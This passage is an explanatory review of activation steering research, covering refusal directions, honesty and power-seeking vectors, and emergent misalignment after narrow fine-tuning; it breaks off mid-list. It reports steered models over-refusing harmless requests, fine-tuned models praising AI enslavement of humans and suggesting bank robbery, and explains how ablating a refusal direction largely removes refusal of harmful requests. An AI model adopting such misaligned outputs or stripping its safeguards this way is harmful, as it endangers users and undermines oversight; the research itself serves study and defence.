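# Activation directions that control broad traits, and whether they foretold the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

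## Directions in a model's activations, and the question they raise

An activation direction is a line through the space of a language model's internal values along which some property of the text varies, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. In 2023 and 2024 researchers learned to find such lines and to push a model along them while it ran. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) used one direction per model to switch refusal off and on in 13 chat models, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (*Representation Engineering*, 2023) used related methods to steer honesty and power-seeking. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model only to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In both lines of work a small change had a wide effect, which raises the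 question of whether the research on directions gave grounds to expect the fine-tuning result.

### Layers, activations and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list rather than replacing it. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows, the list after any layer is therefore the initial list plus everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Here, an activation is the list for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

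The weights are the numbers that the layers use in these calculations. Unlike the activations, they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Developers produce the weights in stages. They first pre-train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This gives a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune a base model into a chat model by training it to follow instructions, hold a dialogue and, usually, refuse harmful requests. Narrow fine-tuning trains a finished model on examples of one limited task.

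Fine-tuning can alter every weight, but many experiments use a cheaper method, the low-rank adapter (LoRA). A layer stores its weights in matrices, and a matrix W turns an input list x into an output list Wx. The adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B and A. The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent directions the adapter can change the output in. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the output changes by (a·x)b, where the dot product a·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A rank-one adapter therefore always moves the output along the line of b, by an amount that depends on the input.

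### Properties as directions

Researchers look for properties in combinations of many activation entries, which geometrically are directions. They do this because a single neuron, one unit inside a layer, tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of content. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in both artificial and biological networks. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic example of a direction, in which the representation of "men" minus that of "women" roughly equals that of "king" minus that of "queen". This shared difference is a direction that represents gender.

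The general claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model encodes a concept as a fixed direction, and that the dot product of an activation with that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. It shows that, in a simplified mathematical model of text, next-token prediction and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together favour linear encoding. But there are well-documented counterexamples, including concepts that occupy several interacting dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

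To compare two directions u and v, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u||v|)

where |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Take u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, and moving an activation two units along u raises its reading along v by 1.2. An intervention aimed at one property can thus shift the reading of another purely through overlap. Some overlap may be unavoidable. If models encode many more concepts than an activation has entries, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

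A researcher who wants a direction for a known property can start from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z's equal to zero

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 2.1 million features for the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers name the features afterwards, based on the texts on which they are most active. The names deserve some caution. Barez and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S can be inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of it. They also describe how autoencoders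 trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction from labelled examples is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, averages the activations within each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts:

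r = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation for texts with the property, and μ₋ is the average for texts without it. Suppose activations had only two entries, with μ₊ = (2, 1) and μ₋ = (0, 1). Then r = (2, 0). The averages differ only in their first entry, so the direction runs along the first axis.

Adding the vector to an activation x, with a chosen strength α, gives

x′ = x + αr

With α = 1, the activation (0.5, 3) becomes (2.5, 3). A vector used in this way is called a steering vector. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built one from two prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They then gave a model the words "I hate you because" to continue. The model produced an insult without steering and a declaration of love with it. Its weights were not changed.

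Removal takes away whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. It uses the unit vector r̂, which is r divided by its own length:

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

In the example where r̂ = (1, 0), the component of (0.5, 3) along r̂ is 0.5, and removing it leaves (0, 3). Papers usually call this removal ablation. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer, but they ablate at every layer and token position so that no later layer can write the component back.

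Removing a direction sets an activation's component along it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If the two averages had been (5, 1) and (3, 1), their difference would still be (2, 0), but an activation with a first entry of zero would lie well outside both groups.

### Why a causal test says more than a correlation

If activations for true and false statements separate along a direction, a simple classifier (a probe) can use that direction to tell the statements apart. This shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained a probe to find a concept in the activations of a text classifier built not to use that concept. When the concept and the task were uncorrelated in the data, the probe performed at chance, about 50%.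 Its accuracy rose as the correlation increased because the probe was picking up the task, even though the classifier still didn't use the concept.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, show that directions that work equally well as probes can differ greatly in their effect on a model. They derived truth directions from statements such as "The city of X is in Y", once by logistic regression (a standard way to fit a classifier) and once by difference in means. The two directions classified a fresh set of statements about the meaning of Spanish words as true or false about equally well. They then added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones). In LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the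 logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means direction scored 0.77. In the larger 70B model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to bring about a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes both tests for truth. Adding the truth direction to a false statement should change the model's answer from "No" to "Yes", and removing it from a true statement should change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

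A researcher can intervene successfully with a direction and still be wrong about what it represents. Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from nonfactual text, contrasting probable with improbable final words, and it scored 0.70 on the same test in the 13B model. They suggest this is because the true Spanish statements also tend to be probable. A successful intervention also does not show that the direction is unique, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal may be only one of several structures in the model involved in refusal.

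### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The main figures come from *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the published paper. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so over 80% of the time, as expected from its training. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice in response to other prompts. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad misbehaviour on unrelated prompts after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples.

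The questions were likely to bring out misbehaviour, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use. The figure also depends on what counts as misaligned. Wang and colleagues, who reproduced the effect at OpenAI, used a stricter definition. They count answers that show malicious intent to harm or control humans, or that promote illegal or unethical acts, but not answers that only express a wish for more power. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and when asked for quick ways to make money, the model gave a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

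According to Wang and colleagues, the result is surprising because people would describe the training task as "producing insecure code" and its effect as something like "being generally evil", and the first description gives no reason to expect the second. They infer that the everyday description of the task misses part of what fine-tuning does to the model's internal representations.

### Breadth, entanglement and the inference under test

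An effect can be wide in two ways. Breadth within a trait means that one direction controls a single trait across many topics and formats, such as refusal of requests about weapons, fraud and defamation. Entanglement across traits means that changing one trait also changes others because they share internal mechanisms. For example, making a model more flattering might also make it more willing to deceive.

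Steering with a direction derived for a trait does not always increase that trait. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), steering with most truth directions derived from a single domain made a model more truthful, but steering with a direction meant to cover all the domains made it less truthful. Showing that traits are entangled also requires measuring the other traits separately. A high cosine similarity between two trait directions suggests entanglement, but it could also arise because the two sets of contrasting texts share an irrelevant feature, such as a hostile tone.

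The distinction depends partly on how one counts traits. If malice is a single trait, then insecure code, violent advice and praise for enslaving humans are all instances of it, and emergent misalignment is a case of breadth. But this reading assumes that the model groups these behaviours together, which was in doubt in 2024. It is safer to start with traits that researchers had defined and measured separately, and ask whether they change together.

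An argument from the early directions to emergent misalignment then needs three links:

1. One direction controls a trait broadly, across topics and formats.
2. Several traits share a direction, so that moving a model along it changes all of them.
3. A narrow weight update moves the model along that shared direction, including on prompts unlike the training examples.

Breadth alone would suggest that a model trained on insecure code will also write insecure code in new programming languages and for new kinds of program, but not that it will express opinions about human enslavement. A shared direction would make that wider spread possible, but training might still leave the direction untouched, for instance by teaching the model a rule that applies only to coding requests. Steering experiments alone cannot show whether fine-tuning will affect the direction, because in those experiments a researcher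 chooses the vector and adds it for every prompt. In fine-tuning, gradient descent determines the change to the weights, constrained only by the training examples.

A forecast made in 2024 could be based only on what researchers had measured by then, even if experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that all three links hold.

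## One direction for refusal across harmful topics

In 2024, the clearest evidence for the first link, that one direction controls a trait across many topics, came from refusal. Chat models refuse requests on many topics, such as weapons, fraud and harassment. Arditi and colleagues found that one vector per model could control refusal across such topics, although each topic could in principle have had its own mechanism. An earlier method, contrastive activation addition, had changed refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in longer answers.

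### How the researchers found the direction

The 13 open chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The Qwen and Yi developers had trained their models to refuse by fine-tuning them on example responses. The Gemma and Llama developers had used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the responses raters prefer.

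For each model, the researchers started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones came from existing collections of test prompts and included requests for a phishing scam and a way to cheat in online exams. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, such as one to describe two benefits of going to college.

A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, whose fixed tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. The researchers calculated the difference in means at every layer for each template token after the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors.

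To choose among the candidates, they used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Generating full answers for every candidate would have taken too long, so they measured the probability P that the model's next token would be one that usually opens its refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They then converted P to log-odds:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is zero when P is 50% and positive when a refusal is more likely than not. A candidate qualified only if adding it to harmless prompts raised the average metric above zero and removing it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The researchers also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply stand for the word "I". Of the remaining candidates, they picked the one whose removal lowered the metric most on harmful prompts.

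This search produced different vectors in different models. The chosen layer was 21 of 80 in the largest Llama 2 model and 62 of 80 in the largest Qwen model. Adding the vector to harmless validation prompts gave an average metric of 7.7 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 99.9%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the average was 0.13, which corresponds to about 53%.

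The researchers searched for a vector that worked, so the result shows that such a vector exists in each model. They describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of the best way to extract the vector. The search didn't guarantee that the vector would work on new prompts, which they tested separately.

### Adding the vector to harmless requests

The researchers' main test of whether the vector was enough to cause refusal used 100 new Alpaca instructions. They added the vector to the activation of every token, at the layer it came from and at its original length (α = 1). That length is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, so adding the vector moves a typical harmless prompt to roughly where harmful prompts lie along the direction. They let each model write up to 512 tokens and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained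 a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

The vector made the models refuse harmless requests, which they rarely did without it. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. It refused to list present continuous verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical. It also refused to write an essay in favour of a lower voting age, saying nobody should encourage voting.

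The vector evidently does more than make the model start its answer with an apology, since the model also writes a justification that fits the topic and, in each of these examples, concerns harm or ethics. The vector may make the model treat yoga as dangerous. It may instead only trigger a refusal, which the model then continues with the kind of reason that refusals in its training data usually contained. Counting stock phrases doesn't show which explanation is right.

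Removing the direction largely ended refusal on 100 new harmful instructions from ten categories, including harassment, malware, fraud and privacy, and changed most other measured abilities little. The training prompts had no topic labels, and a single vector for each model, calculated from that model's own activations, worked across all ten categories. This is good evidence that one direction can control one trait across many topics.

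### The direction in base models

In an appendix, the researchers investigated where the direction comes from. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models, and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. The base models showed much the same pattern, although they had received no safety training.

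The researchers conclude that pre-training probably produces the direction and safety training then connects it to refusal.

This comparison is only correlational, because it didn't involve adding or removing the direction in the base models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support, citing a 2024 study in which Connor Kissane and colleagues found that base models already refuse to a substantial extent and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them.

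The base-model result was arguably more useful than the steering result for predicting emergent misalignment, because it suggested that fine-tuning can change behaviour by using a direction that already exists. But it concerned developers' general safety training, and did not show that training on one narrow task would work the same way.

The result also casts doubt on the name "refusal direction". If a model that has not learned to refuse still shows the direction on harmful prompts, the direction may track harmful content. Arditi and colleagues say they use the name only to describe what the direction does, and that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" or have no simple meaning. They couldn't settle this with their method, because the harmful prompts in their data were also the prompts that the models refused.

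### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless instructions that it refused. They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, looking at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template in each prompt.

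At each position they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused (μ_HR) and for harmless instructions that it accepted (μ_HA). They then scored the mismatched prompts:

s = cos(x, μ_HR) − cos(x, μ_HA)

A positive score means the activation x is closer to the refused harmful group. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model accepted mostly had positive scores, and harmless prompts that it refused mostly had negative scores, so the activations there grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

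The researchers then computed a direction at each position by difference in means. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so to tell the two apart, they followed each harmless instruction with a question about it. For example, after "how to kill the lights in my room?" they asked whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to a yes, such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

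Zhao and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request and the refusal direction does not. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. "No" is the correct judgement in this test, but the refusal direction might directly make "No" more likely because it is a negative reply, and this could hide a change in judgement.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later replicated the test, with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also seemed to reverse 23% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it reversed none in a stricter comparison with a random vector of matched length. The paper also compares four models and finds that refusal depended on harmfulness in two of them and on moral content more broadly in one,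 while the result for the fourth was unclear.

There is clearer evidence that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are geometrically separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts differed most in the middle layers, while the change in activations that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The cosine similarity between this change and the harmfulness direction did not exceed 0.10 at any layer.

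On this account, most of the 2024 vectors probably do represent refusal. In nine of the 13 models, Arditi and colleagues took the vector from the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal. The vectors may still contain some of the harmfulness signal, because the two sets of prompts used to compute them differed in both harmfulness and refusal. That would help explain why base models also showed the pattern.

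Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions from different categories were more alike. A model's refusal signal therefore seems to be more general across topics than its harmfulness signal. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal barely changed, so a model can learn to accept harmful requests while still distinguishing them internally from harmless ones.

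### Cones of refusal directions

Even if the direction does represent refusal, it may not be the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for others with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a candidate vector had to steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it had to end refusals of harmful requests while barely changing answers to harmless ones.

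They then searched for whole regions in which every vector met these conditions. The regions are cones, which consist of all the vectors

v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂. The weights can't be negative because subtracting one of the b's would work against refusal.

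The researchers trained cones with more and more dimensions and tested 256 vectors from each. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the vectors had little effect, and this decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller models, possibly because their activations have less room for separate directions. An activation has 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

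Directions at right angles can still affect each other. If r·v = 0, removing v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged at that layer, but the next layer's output along r can depend on the component along v. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this indirect effect with a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

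They therefore looked for pairs that met a stricter condition, where removing one direction does not change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal better than random vectors, although each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests they influence partly separate mechanisms.

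The researchers acknowledge a limitation in their evidence for separate mechanisms. They optimised all the vectors towards the same target responses, which they had generated using the original difference-in-means direction. The search may therefore have been biased towards finding several routes to one mechanism rather than separate mechanisms.

These results are consistent with the finding that one vector is enough to control refusal, but they contradict the idea that only one vector can. Two directions with a cosine similarity of zero may still control the same behaviour, so researchers can't conclude from geometry alone that the two control different behaviours.

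### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests, but chat models decline requests for other reasons too. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Two cover requests beyond the model's abilities, including those that treat it as a human with a body. Another two cover requests that are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last is over-refusal, in which models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

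They calculated a difference in means for each category, using 32 prompts per class. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety directions were more similar to one another than to directions for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when the researchers added them. The test used 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. The table gives the refusal rates after steering for five of the 11 directions. In each cell, the first number is for prompts the model should refuse and the second is for prompts it should answer.

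| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety refusals | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |
| Over-refusal | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |

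None of these directions made a model better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones; refusals of both rose together. Directions are hard to compare when refusal rates are near 100%, but Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off with weaker steering, although the non-safety directions approached the limit more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where it barely changed the refusal rates.

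The style of refusal depended on the direction. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it is not a person, and the one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Safety directions produced replies about harm or illegality.

Distinct directions can have the same main effect. For example, let v₁ = (0.7, 0.7, 0) and v₂ = (0.7, 0, 0.7), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Suppose the first entry affects whether the model refuses and the other two affect the wording. Adding either vector then raises refusal by the same amount but changes the wording differently.

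Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found evidence for such a structure. For each category, they identified the features that were active more often on correctly refused prompts than on correctly answered ones. A small core of features recurred across the categories, but many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, belonged to only one or a few. Steering with the average of the directions of a category's top ten features produced much the same trade-off as before, while random features had a much weaker effect.

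The core may partly reflect their choice to read the features at the token just before the model's reply, where different kinds of refusal would be expected to converge. They note that earlier positions might show more of the differences between these kinds. Their feature labels also may not hold across datasets, a common problem with such labels. Some shared features seemed to concern harm in one dataset and the model's limitations in another.

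The directions were less interchangeable when the researchers removed them. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the non-safety categories. Across the pooled test prompts, removing most single-category directions had little effect, but removing one derived from all 11 categories reduced refusal broadly. So the categories share a component, but a direction from one category may capture it poorly.

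*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reproduces the original result for harmful requests and finds that the directions for refusing them are very similar across tasks. This is compatible with the differences Joad and colleagues found, since those are largest between safety refusals and other kinds of refusal. The findings on over-refusal are harder to reconcile. In the 2026 paper, the activations of harmless prompts that the model refused lay among those of prompts it answered. Zhao and colleagues found the same at the end of the instruction, but at the end of the template they found these activations among those of refused prompts. The result may therefore depend on the model or the token position.

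### A shared control

The 2024 claim holds up best as a claim about controlling refusal. In many chat models, one vector is enough to change refusal across a wide range of harmful topics, and vectors for quite different kinds of refusal mostly change behaviour in the same way. The claim does not accurately describe how models represent refusal, because they encode harmfulness separately and have several refusal directions, along with features for particular kinds of refusal.

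Researchers still use the original direction as a measure. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that the cosine similarity between this direction and activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about 0.34 for harmful reference prompts and 0.03 for benign ones. It is less clear how far the control extends to newer kinds of model. Joad and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in a model that reasons before it answers, the written-out reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal.

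The first link requires only a shared control, because it concerns what happens when a model moves along a direction. But if many different vectors can produce the same refusals, a change in how often a model refuses does not show which of them has changed. Researchers have to measure activations as well as behaviour to find out whether fine-tuning has moved a model along a particular direction.

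## Steering honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking

Refusal is easy to measure because models tend to refuse in stock phrases, which researchers can count. Honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) have no such marker, so researchers have to judge the content of a model's answers. Three steering methods from 2023 made it possible to test whether a single direction controls a trait like these. The results are less consistent than those for refusal.

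### Activation addition

The "Love" minus "Hate" example comes from activation addition, the simplest of the three methods. Turner and colleagues need only one pair of prompts:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations entering a chosen layer.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other, token by token, and multiply the result by a chosen strength.
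4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the first few tokens at the same layer, and let the model continue.

The intervention touches only the opening tokens, but attention carries its effect to later ones.

The researchers tested the method on topic, sentiment and toxicity, but not on honesty, sycophancy or power-seeking. When steered at the best layer with a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt, GPT-2-XL used wedding-related words in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model continued negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 42% to 67%, although the text became less fluent.

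The prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to the intended property, and many pairs fail. When Turner and colleagues contrasted "Love" with a blank prompt instead of "Hate", the model kept producing insults. At a strength of 100, a wedding vector produced broken sentences. The researchers tried various pairs until they found ones that worked, and each showcase example is the most compelling of three completions. These examples therefore show that steering is possible, but not how often a new vector will work.

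In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) suggest that subtracting an opposite prompt may help because it removes a component common to all text. A model's activations are not centred on zero, so the average for any set of texts contains a large common component. The researchers averaged the activations for loving texts and subtracted the average for ordinary text. In GPT-2 Small, the resulting vector reduced toxicity more than the "Love" minus "Hate" pair did, while the loving average without the subtraction did worse.

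### Finding an honesty direction

Zou and colleagues used contrasting instructions instead of contrasting words. They told a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and supplied the same true statement as its reply in both cases. They cut the reply off after each successive token and recorded the activation at the last remaining token. Because only the instruction differed, any difference between the activations came from it.

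To turn the differences into one direction, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They first reversed the sign of every second difference:

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ(aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations under the honest and dishonest instructions. The reversal matters because PCA normally begins by subtracting the average. Suppose two differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA would pick the second axis, not the first, which the differences share. Reversing the second difference gives (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Subtracting their average, (0, 1), leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so PCA picks the first axis. The researchers call the resulting direction a reading vector. PCA does not determine which end stands for honesty, so they use labelled examples to decide.

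The reading vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. This alone is weak evidence of an honesty direction, because the vector might only reflect which instruction the model received.

A harder test used situations that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to lie. When asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, a 33-billion-parameter model claimed self-defence, and the vector registered much more dishonesty than when the model admitted to copying homework. These are individual examples without a measured success rate. The vector also registered dishonesty when the model only considered lying. In one answer, the model admitted to a bad exam grade, but a phrase about the temptation to claim a better one still produced the signal. The vector may therefore respond to the topic of lying as well as to actual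 lies.

### Steering towards honesty

Zou and colleagues added the reading vector to make a model honest and subtracted it to make the model lie. One model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but when they subtracted the vector, it said the highest mountain was in the United States.

For a quantitative test, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model gets a question right if it assigns the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. The researchers made new vectors for it by adding either "Give a truthful answer" or "Give an untruthful answer" to Alpaca instructions, so the vectors came from text quite unlike the test questions. The table shows the accuracy of two Llama 2 chat models under each form of control.

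| Control | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Vectors calculated for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained adapter | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The largest gains came from vectors that changed with the input. For each question, the researchers ran the model with both instructions, took the difference between the activations, and added a quarter of it at every third layer across much of the network. This required more than three times the usual computation. These vectors can point in a different direction for each question, so their success does not show that a single direction controls honesty.

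Steering with the fixed reading vector is the relevant test of that claim. It raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points in the smaller model and 6.5 in the larger one. These gains are modest, but asking the models to be more truthful had not raised their accuracy.

It is also debatable whether the gains reflect honesty. Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements and an honest model as one that says what it believes. They argue that the models were dishonest on TruthfulQA, since the right answer could be read from their activations more often than they chose it. In the 13B model, a reading vector for truthfulness picked the right answer 50% to 54% of the time, depending on the examples used to find it, compared with 35.9% for the model's own choices. But TruthfulQA measures only whether answers are correct, so a vector that made a model less likely to repeat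 popular misconceptions would raise the score even if the model had not been concealing a belief.

### Power-seeking and immorality

The main power-seeking result did not come from adding a vector. Zou and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which change the model's weights, to reproduce the effect of a vector. They again used Alpaca instructions, but told the model to pretend to be in a game, playing a highly "power-seeking and immoral" character in one version and a "power-averse and moral" one in the other. The difference between the activations for the two versions gave a vector v for each input. They then trained the adapter to minimise

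|x′ − (x + αv)|

where x is the original model's activation for the plain instruction and x′ is the activation with the adapter. The adapter thus learned to produce the shifted activations without any mention of a character. They used the same settings as for honesty, with adapters of rank 8 on the attention weights, α = 5 and only 40 to 80 training steps.

They evaluated the adapted models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores players on how much power they seek, how immorally they act and how well they do in the game. The table shows the averages over 30 games.

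| Model and control | Game reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, none | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, away from power and immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, none | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, away from power and immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Every score moved in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. Steering away from power-seeking lowered the power score by about six points in both models. Steering towards it raised the score by 1.8 points in the 7B model and 0.1 in the 13B model. Each average came from 30 games, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

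Power-seeking and immorality changed together because the researchers had targeted both with the same adapter. The result can't show that the two traits share a direction, since the adapter could equally have learned two separate changes.

The experiment is still relevant to fine-tuning because it shows that a small change to the weights, learned from everyday instructions, can affect a model's choices in games it did not train on. But the researchers specified how the activations should change, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning developers specify only the text the model should produce.

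### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, returned to adding a fixed vector, but calculated it from hundreds of question pairs. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. The researchers made two copies of the text, one ending in the letter A and the other in B, and recorded the activation at that letter. They then averaged the differences over all the questions for a behaviour:

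v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

The matching letter labels the answer that shows the behaviour. The vector is the usual difference in means, but the two sets of texts are identical except for their last letter, which removes many irrelevant differences.

A single answer letter can carry information about a trait. When the researchers let the model continue after each letter, it usually justified the answer. After the agreeable answer to a question from a Sikh user, for example, it began its explanation with "As a Sikh, I completely agree". From about a third of the way through the network, the activations at the letters also separated by behaviour, not just by whether the letter was A or B.

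To steer the model, they added the vector to every token after the user's prompt, at a single layer. They tested seven behaviours:

- coordination with other AI systems at the expense of human interests
- corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and modification
- hallucination, or making up facts
- myopic reward, a preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later
- survival instinct
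- sycophancy
- refusal

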